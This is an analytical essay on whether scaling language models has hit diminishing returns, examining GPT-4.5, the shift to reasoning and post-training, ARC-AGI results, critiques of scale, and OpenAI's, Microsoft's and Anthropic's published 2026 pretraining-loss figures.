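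The argument also doesn't need its middle column, intelligence. Since intelligence has no natural unit, anyone can define it as the logarithm of resources, which makes Altman's first observation true by definition. That leaves only the relationship between resources and value to test. Altman gives figures for falling prices, including a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but none for value. His claim about value is an assertion, and his company needs investors to believe it. Ord's doubts about OpenAI's charts of revenue and compute apply here too, because revenue can rise with spending for reasons other than better models.

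Merali's translation trial allows a rough estimate of how much use a larger model would need to pay for itself. At a wage of $30 an hour, the 51 seconds saved per task by a tenfold increase in compute are worth about 43 cents. If the larger model cost $1 billion more to train and nothing extra to run, it would have to help with about 2.3 billion such tasks to recover that cost. If the next tenfold increase cost $10 billion and saved another 51 seconds per task, it would need about 23 billion tasks. With these assumptions, larger models pay for themselves only if their use grows about as fast as their cost.

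The result changes if the larger model can do the whole job without the translator. It would then save ten minutes of human work, worth $5, and 200 million tasks would cover the first billion dollars. So value could jump when a model becomes reliable enough for people to stop checking its work, even if its measured ability rises only a little. Merali's trials timed people working alongside a model, so they cannot show whether or when that happens.

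## Did larger models stop paying off in 2024 and 2025?

In late 2024, the debate over diminishing returns spread from research papers to the news. The press reported that OpenAI's next large model was a disappointment, and several well-known researchers said the era of scaling was over. Over the next year, models kept getting better at mathematics and programming, mostly without larger pretraining runs.

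### Orion and the reports of a wall

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on a model that OpenAI was training under the code name Orion. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who had tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In some areas, such as coding, it might not have been reliably better. OpenAI had formed a team to find ways to keep improving its models as new training data ran short. Sam Altman had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model, according to a passage quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*.

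These stories and many others retold one article that relied on anonymous employees, and the details changed in the retelling. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) reported that Orion had matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training and that the remaining 80% was unlikely to bring significant advances. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training.

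The scaling law gives a less gloomy forecast. Orion probably used about ten times GPT-4's compute, so a fifth of its training used about twice as much compute as GPT-4's entire run. It is unsurprising that Orion only matched GPT-4 at that stage, because a network built for a long run is too large for the text it has seen so far and its learning rate is still high. By the end of the run, Orion had used five times as much compute as at that stage. With Hoffmann's constants, a fivefold increase in compute, balanced between network size and training text, lowers the excess loss by about a fifth.

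### What GPT-4.5 could do

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. OpenAI (2025) called it "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" in the document describing its safety tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) claimed that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities. Altman was more cautious, warning that the model "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks" (Kahn, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Fortune). OpenAI wrote in the first version of its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but deleted the line within hours.

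The table shows some of OpenAI's own scores. GPT-4o was its standard model at the time, and o3-mini was a small model that reasons at length before answering. The last column is GPT-4.5's odds of success divided by GPT-4o's.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | 2.7× |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 2.2× |
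| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 5.7× |
| MMMLU, exam questions in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 1.3× |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, paid programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 1.6× |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 1.4× |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. Its gain on exam questions was small but still meant a fifth fewer mistakes. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type, a lead of roughly 50 to 95 Elo points. GPT-4.5 also recalled far more facts than o3-mini, but o3-mini, a smaller model trained to work through problems, easily beat it in mathematics and software repairs.

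GPT-4.5 was also expensive, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens (Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). Its output price was 15 times that of GPT-4o, which was $10 per million tokens at the end of 2024. Kahn put the difference at 15 to 30 times, depending on the kind of token. On release day, OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers. About six weeks later, it announced that it would phase the model out, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*.

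For customers, GPT-4.5 was therefore worse value than GPT-4o on most work. Doubling the odds of success at 15 times the price is worthwhile only where a mistake is costly or no cheaper model can do the job. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said on launch day that pretraining had "begun to offer diminishing returns".

### Against the law or against expectations?

A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts, used GPT-4.5 as an example of the gap between technical and economic returns. They wrote that OpenAI discontinued it "although it achieved technical improvements consistent with scaling laws". They cite a single source for this claim and give no loss or score. The next section covers GPT-4.5's measured loss, which is the most direct check.

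The public's expectations are easier to reconstruct. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5 but chose a more modest name when the model didn't improve as much as GPT-4 had. Each whole number in the GPT series had stood for roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, and Orion was a smaller step. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, describing the run as "aiming for another 10x jump", and *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same figure.

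With Hoffmann's constants, a hundredfold increase in training compute, as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, halves the excess loss, while a tenfold increase, as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, cuts it by 29%. Better algorithms widen the difference, because GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3 and GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4. If methods become four times as efficient each year, as tmychow assumes, effective compute rose several thousandfold in the first interval and about 160-fold in the second. The scaling law therefore predicted a much smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

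tmychow also tried to test the law itself. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, over eight months. Methods changed little in that time, so the differences between the models come mainly from compute. tmychow fitted the relation between pretraining compute and benchmark scores in this family, then extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 landed on the line or above it.

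The test is only suggestive, because it applies a trend from Meta's models to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained on other text and with two more years of improvements in post-training. Those improvements should have lifted GPT-4.5 above any line that reflects compute alone, so pretraining could have fallen short even if the score is on the line. A reader of the essay similarly argued that the effects are very hard to separate without access to the base models.

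Users compared GPT-4.5 with more recent models than the original GPT-4. Between the two, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models, and each had already delivered part of the improvement. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a few days before GPT-4.5, and it scored higher in early tests. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an earlier and smaller Claude model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

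Nothing in the public record of 2025 shows that GPT-4.5 hit diminishing returns in the narrow sense, meaning results worse than the known scaling law predicts. The model disappointed people who expected a new generation and customers who could buy most of the same ability for much less.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to improvements in post-training, the further training that shapes a base model for use. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then new techniques for training models to reason, mainly by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for reaching correct answers), made post-training compute far more productive. Tripling post-training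 compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it required much less additional compute.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. If both bring the same gain, the developer will choose post-training. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, so $20 million of pretraining would be enough where $200 million was needed before. Epoch calls this estimate rough because the data are limited and the figure varies between benchmarks.

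This explains how ability could rise while size did not, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch attributes this to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large network, and carefully designed tasks, which take time to build. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's lead in coding, so it pushed a smaller model as far as it could. Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

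Scaling post-training takes less compute than scaling pretraining only while post-training is small. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling it would then take as much additional compute as tripling pretraining did. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good text or good tasks for reinforcement learning.

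Commercial models had begun shrinking before reasoning models appeared. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, inferred their sizes from their price and speed. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. GPT-4o generated text two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo at a third of the price per token, so Erdil guessed that it had around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. He named several causes. Demand for AI products had grown so fast that the cost of running a model mattered more than the cost of training it, which favours small networks trained for longer. Developers had also learned to distil large models, using their output to teach small ones. Distillation makes size look less useful than it is, because the small model's ability depends partly on a large model that users never see.

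### ARC-AGI and the arrival of reasoning

ARC-AGI-1, a test that François Chollet published in 2019, seemed to show most clearly that pretraining alone had stalled. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so knowing a lot of text helps little. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4o about 5%. GPT-4.5, with around 700 times GPT-3's compute, reached about 10%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it could use far more compute on each puzzle.

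The large jump in scores came from reasoning, and no one got close to it by enlarging the pretraining run. But the low scores were also at the bottom of an S-curve, where real progress adds few points. Going from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the odds of success. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o by about the same factor on GPQA, where that added 18 points. The early o3 had also trained on many of the public puzzles, which explains some of its lead.

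By July 2026 the test no longer separated the best models. The ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later test that puts models into unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working text. Both scores came from the same network, so its size doesn't explain the gap.

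### Smaller, later models that beat larger, earlier ones

Computer scientist Sara Hooker made the broadest case against scale in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay circulating by January 2026. Much of it builds on her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On a public leaderboard for open models, the average daily best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in two years, and a growing number of much larger models scored below the best small one.

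Hooker credits better training data and better methods. Removing duplicates and poor material from the data can make up for having fewer parameters. Instruction tuning, distillation, step-by-step reasoning and access to tools all improve a model with little or no extra training compute. She also argues that larger networks use their extra parameters inefficiently, because small models already learn the common patterns. The extra parameters go mostly to rare patterns, so learning a very small fraction of the data takes a great deal of compute. The quantization model describes the same long tail of rare patterns, but Hooker draws a more pessimistic conclusion from it.

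Falcon and BLOOM, however, are older as well as larger than the models that beat them, and their developers used different text and methods. Training length alone can also reverse a ranking, because the scaling law predicts that a small model trained on enough text will beat a much larger one that was undertrained. By Hoffmann's formula, a network of BLOOM's size trained on 300 billion tokens, the usual amount for large models before Chinchilla, has a loss of about 2.00. A network of 8 billion parameters reaches the same loss with 2.6 trillion tokens and less than half the compute.

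A fair test of size compares models from the same year trained with the same recipe. Within the Llama 3 family, the larger models score higher, and tmychow's trend line depends on this. Hooker's leaderboard shows the whole curve of score against size moving up over time, which doesn't mean the curve is flattening. If methods improve quickly, a new model with 8 billion parameters can outscore a two-year-old model with 180 billion, even though a new model with 180 billion would beat both.

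Her evidence does support two narrower conclusions. First, compute is a bad guide to ability when the models come from different years. This was her main point in 2024, when she criticised laws that single out models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Second, a lead gained through size fades quickly, much as Gundlach and colleagues predict for developers with small budgets. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) quotes her further claim that scaling laws predict pretraining loss reliably but give "murky or inconsistent" results for performance on actual tasks. The studies of single benchmarks described earlier mostly support this.

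### Who said that scaling was over

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once a leading advocate of scale, was among the best-known sceptics. He told Reuters in late 2024 that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". A year later he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In both accounts, the next advance has to come from new ideas. He still wanted big computers for the research, and told Reuters that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever.

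Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." He wants systems that predict a compressed, abstract state of the world instead of the next word, and that learn from the results of their own actions. He could be right even if each doubling in size kept improving language models, because steady gains could still approach a limit below human ability.

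Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science, called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger" when it appeared, and Dubach reports his view that GPT-5 was only a marginal improvement on GPT-4, visible through careful measurement. GPT-5 is weak evidence about scale, though, if OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Marcus's 2026 *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* cites a disappointing model from Meta and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI "was not built right first time around". Musk was talking about the whole company, and a badly run project can fail even if the scaling law holds. Epoch's example of Llama 4 Behemoth supports Marcus better, because the model used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

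Others thought it was premature to say that model scaling was over, including Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024). That month, Erdil estimated an 80% chance, roughly, that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years, a slower pace than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that more compute for initial training was still improving models, although a growing share of the gains came from techniques applied after it.

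tmychow argued for returning to larger networks because they can save money. Reinforcement learning improves performance on the kinds of task it covers, so a developer with varied customers has to pay for it again in each area, while pretraining improves most areas at once. Users also pay for every token of a model's reasoning, so a larger network that costs five times as much per token but needs only a tenth of the tokens halves the bill. But Erdil estimated that a network with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, close to the price of hiring a person for the same task. He guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters with longer reasoning would get most of the business.

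## What do the loss figures published in 2026 show?

Companies that sell language models rarely publish the loss of their base models, so people arguing over GPT-4.5 had to rely on benchmark scores, prices and anonymous accounts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models in Jakub Pachocki's essay, and Microsoft and Anthropic released figures soon afterwards. OpenAI's figures show that pretraining loss was still falling, and fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. They are much weaker evidence about whether larger networks caused the fall.

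### The values and the abilities attached to them

Pachocki measured the loss of every base model on the same code, which came from OpenAI's codebase and had been kept out of training. He chose it because OpenAI relies on the loss on this code more than any other number to judge its pretraining. His chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an internal model, and his text gives rounded values for a few of them. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave more values in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 listed Kaplan's values in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

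| Model | Loss of its base model | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% | – |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | – |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

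The third column gives e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual next tokens. Pachocki also associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and he writes that the important results began when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects more such abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

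Pachocki matched these abilities to loss levels after the fact. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point more bluntly. Du and colleagues had stronger evidence for their threshold, because models of three different sizes all began to score above chance at about the same loss. Pachocki has one model at each level, and each had both a lower loss and better post-training than the one before. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows cause and effect, since nearly everything about these models improves over time.

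### From 40% to 47%

The rise from 40% to 47% in the typical probability compounds from token to token, so the probability that a model assigns to an average ten-token line of code goes from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 2,000. The gain may also be concentrated in a few places, because much of any program is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that has just appeared. If the whole fall of 0.15 nats came from one token in ten, the loss on those tokens fell by 1.5 nats, enough to raise the probability of the right token from 10% to 45%.

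The share of the learnable loss that this fall removed depends on the floor, which is unknown, so the next table gives results for four possible values. The last column estimates how much more compute would have produced the same fall if nothing else had changed. The estimate uses Hoffmann's constants, which imply that excess loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15.

| Assumed floor | Excess at a loss of 0.91 | Excess at a loss of 0.76 | Fall in excess | Equivalent increase in compute |
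|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 16% | about 3× |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 25% | about 7× |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% | about 80× |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% | about 4,000× |

The same two measurements could represent anything from a threefold to a four-thousandfold increase. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted their exponents to a general mixture of text, and the exponents for one company's code may differ.

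Pachocki claims that as loss approaches its floor, progress will appear to slow, but smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The quantization model offers one way this could be true. If the floor is 0.6 nats, and the loss above it is proportional to the number of learned skills raised to the power −0.34 (Hoffmann's exponent for model size), then a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.86 multiplies the number of skills by about 1.7. An equal fall from 0.76 to 0.71 triples it.

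An equal drop in loss also takes more compute near the floor. By the same constants, going from 0.91 to 0.86 takes about 3 times the compute, while going from 0.76 to 0.71 takes about 12 times. In both cases, the number of skills grows roughly as the 0.44 power of compute. So Pachocki can be right that each hundredth of a nat is worth more near the floor, even though each tenfold increase in compute still multiplies the number of skills by about the same factor.

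His claim is also hard to test while the floor is unknown. If loss stops falling, a developer could say that its models are close to the floor and getting much smarter, or that its pretraining has run into trouble. Only measurements of ability could show which is true.

### GPT-4.5 against the scaling law

The new figures allow a rough check of whether GPT-4.5 followed the scaling law. OpenAI had aimed for about ten times GPT-4's compute, and Hoffmann's constants predict that a tenfold increase removes 29% of the excess loss, meaning the loss above an irreducible floor. The measured loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.876, which is 11% of the excess if the floor is 0.6 and 6% if it is 0.3. For the fall to equal 29%, the floor would have to be about 0.79, but OpenAI's later models have already reached losses below that. Two years of better methods should also have made the fall larger than the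 scaling law predicts from compute alone.

On these numbers, GPT-4.5 did worse than the power law predicted, which would be diminishing returns in Gwern's narrow sense. But the result is weak evidence, because OpenAI has not published the loss it expected, and only a forecast fitted to its own data and code would be a fair standard. GPT-4.5 may also have trained on a mixture with relatively little code, which would raise its loss on this text without making it worse at other things.

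A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens could matter even more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o moved to one called o200k, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and the loss per token is higher. If the newer tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would equal about 0.96 on the newer scale. Assuming the floor is still 0.6 per new token, GPT-4.5 would then have removed 23% of the excess instead of 11%, making its shortfall modest rather than clear.

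### The bend in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post METR published on 24 November. They plotted the loss against release date and fitted two straight segments that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

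At the earlier rate, the loss would take about three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. At the later rate, it would take between five and six months. The later rate cannot continue for long if the floor is anywhere near 0.6, because the loss would reach that level about a year after it hit 0.76.

The slow segment averages a steep drop and a long flat stretch. At 0.022 a year, the loss falls by 0.07 to 0.09 in total, which is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. OpenAI released those two models within months of each other, and the loss then hardly moved for nearly three years. The loss therefore fell much more than seven times as fast in 2026 as in the flat years, but this was not the first steep drop in the series. The fit is also loosely constrained, because it has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two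 slopes and the date of the bend) and at most 13 points.

One ordinary explanation for the steep segment is that OpenAI caught up on delayed work. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the timing matches what outsiders already knew. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Later runs could use the chips that had accumulated in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it. If it is right, part of the steep segment comes from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once, and the rate should drop again.

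Pachocki's explanation is compatible with this. He attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI systems doing the research. He adds that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

In a separate study of Anthropic, METR put much more weight on automation than Pachocki did. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and estimated that greater use of AI in research and development could explain about 80% of the acceleration. Pachocki was explaining loss, not task performance, so the two explanations do not directly conflict.

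The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions the estimate in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to AI agents doing research, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup could not have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, adopted later.

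Automation could affect returns to scale by creating a loop. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas. Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in an avalanche as soon as 2027, as the mathematics results did. The return on a larger network would then include the improvements it finds for its successors, which scaling laws don't measure. So far the evidence for such a loop in pretraining is Pachocki's remark about the newest models, and he gives no figure for its size.

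### How much of the fall came from size?

OpenAI's chart has release dates on the horizontal axis. The essay gives no parameter counts or training compute, so nobody outside the company can plot loss against either. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, reads the chart as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau. But Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also says he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which is the plot needed to answer the question about diminishing returns.

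Loss can stay flat over time while efficiency improves a lot. GPT-4o had almost the same measured loss as GPT-4 but, if the sizes Erdil gives are roughly right, only a ninth of the parameters. Developers can also lower the loss a good deal without enlarging the network, so a steep drop over time doesn't necessarily come from scale.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much such improvements are worth. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 recipe was OLMo-2's. By then, the public collections came from scrapes of the whole internet and were filtered more cleverly, for example with a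 classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. This is about 1/30,000 of what GPT-3 used, and enough to train a network of roughly 290 million parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Because the training text differed between models, comparing their loss on one fixed dataset would have been unfair, so Patel and Han compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times.

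Improvements to the recipe and to the text had nearly independent effects. A simple model that adds the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two factors gives a gain over six years equivalent to about 44 times the compute, or about 1.9 times a year. That is less than the threefold annual gain in efficiency that Ord cites. Still, if the 44-fold gain carried over to loss, it would reduce the excess loss by 43% under Hoffmann's constants without any added compute, which is a larger reduction than a tenfold increase in compute achieves.

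Patel and Han give reasons to expect different results at the scale of commercial models. A small network has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb poor text along with the good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers must repeat it many times, which eventually hurts performance. Better recipes may matter more for large models, because much of the work on network design made very large runs possible by preventing exploding gradients, memory shortages and overly slow training. A comparison at 10¹⁹ operations does not capture this contribution, since those problems hardly arise at that scale.

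If most of the progress came from better text, it could stall once developers have filtered the internet as well as they can, unless text written by models can make up the shortage. Patel and Han did not test this, and say they have no particular reason to expect a stall. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they cite, points out that automated researchers could be good at improving training data, because they could try many versions and measure the results.

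Anthropic's disclosures also suggest that compute is not the whole explanation. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. OpenAI intended GPT-4.5 to use ten times as much, which would be about twice the 10²⁶ limit Kaplan gave. Much of Anthropic's progress in 2026 therefore came from models trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest model of early 2025.

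### One small set of company code

Every figure in OpenAI's series comes from a single dataset, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the dataset is small. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

A small dataset does not add much random error to comparisons between models, because all of them are tested on the same text. Leakage is a bigger risk. If the newest models' training data contained near-copies of 5% of the held-out code, and the models predicted that code almost perfectly, their average loss would drop by about 5%, or 0.045 nats from GPT-4's level. Leakage would have to reach about 16% to explain the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76, and a company that uses this loss to guide its research would be likely to notice that. Leakage might exaggerate the bend, but it is unlikely to explain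 all of it.

The tokenizer cannot explain the bend either, unless OpenAI changed it again. The known switch came with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz describes the newer tokenizer's use only for that model. Microsoft says it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, which indicates that the 2026 losses are comparable with one another. The switch mainly affects comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with later models, where it would make early progress look smaller than it was.

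A lower loss on code may also reflect a larger share of code in training. Raschka lists deciding how much code to include among the unglamorous sources of future gains. Developers had strong commercial reasons to add more code in 2025 and 2026, because programming had become a main use of their models. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's codebase better even if it were no larger, used no more compute and were no better at other subjects. Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote that predicting code is a poor proxy for the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they had trained on. He suggests reporting the loss on general text as well. Doing so for the same 13 models would show whether the bend reflects pretraining in general or is specific to code.

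### Ability rose while the loss stood still

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its models became far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, this progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Kaplan made the same point with numbers by comparing the losses with an Anthropic version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score.

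| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as expected if OpenAI built both on the same base model, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because it reasons before answering. GPT-4.5 doesn't reason first, so its ten-point lead over GPT-4o is a fairer measure of how much a larger pretraining run improved the score, though some of that lead probably came from better post-training. Anthropic gained as much without a better base model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

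The index also allows a rough comparison between the years when the loss was nearly flat and the year when it fell steeply. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives that model a score of 155 on the public index, 28 points above GPT-4o's score on Anthropic's version. That gain took 19 months, during which the loss hardly moved, so the index rose about 18 points a year. Epoch's page puts the best score since then at 173, another 18 points in a year or less. Even allowing for the difference between the two versions of the index, its rise did not speed up by anything close to the factor of seven that METR found for loss.

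Several explanations are possible. Post-training may have slowed just as pretraining recovered, an index point may be harder to gain at 170 than at 130, or a lower loss on code may add less to these benchmarks than Pachocki's thresholds suggest. The comparison does not show which is correct, but it does show that a steep fall in loss is, by itself, weak evidence that ability is rising faster.

Reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute at the time of answering all arrived within a few months and contributed to the gains of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Three of Epoch's four measures show an acceleration then. The exception is based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which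 would mean that part of the acceleration was specific to the kinds of task developers trained for.

Measurements of paid work also suggest slower progress in 2026 than the loss figures do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI on the length of real tasks that its models finish 80% of the time. From June to October, during the steep part of the loss curve, this length grew much more slowly than predicted by METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts rapid progress. Naam, a sceptic about fast timelines, concludes that benchmarks exaggerate ability because they favour tasks that a computer can grade. However, the data cover only four months, and staff change the tasks they give a model as they learn what it can do.

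### Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures

Microsoft published the only figure from another company that is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, which OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 44% for the right token, and Suleyman described it as similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Because a second company's model also had a loss well below GPT-4.5's 0.876, the low losses of 2026 are less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's methods or to leaked code. However, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology, so the two companies' results are not fully independent.

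Suleyman proposed reporting bits per byte, which is the total loss on a text in bits divided by its length in bytes, to compare models from companies that use different tokenizers. Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.82 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while another's has a loss of 0.90 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. The first model's loss is 0.296 bits per byte and the second's is 0.289, so the second predicts the text slightly better despite its higher loss per token. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same dataset.

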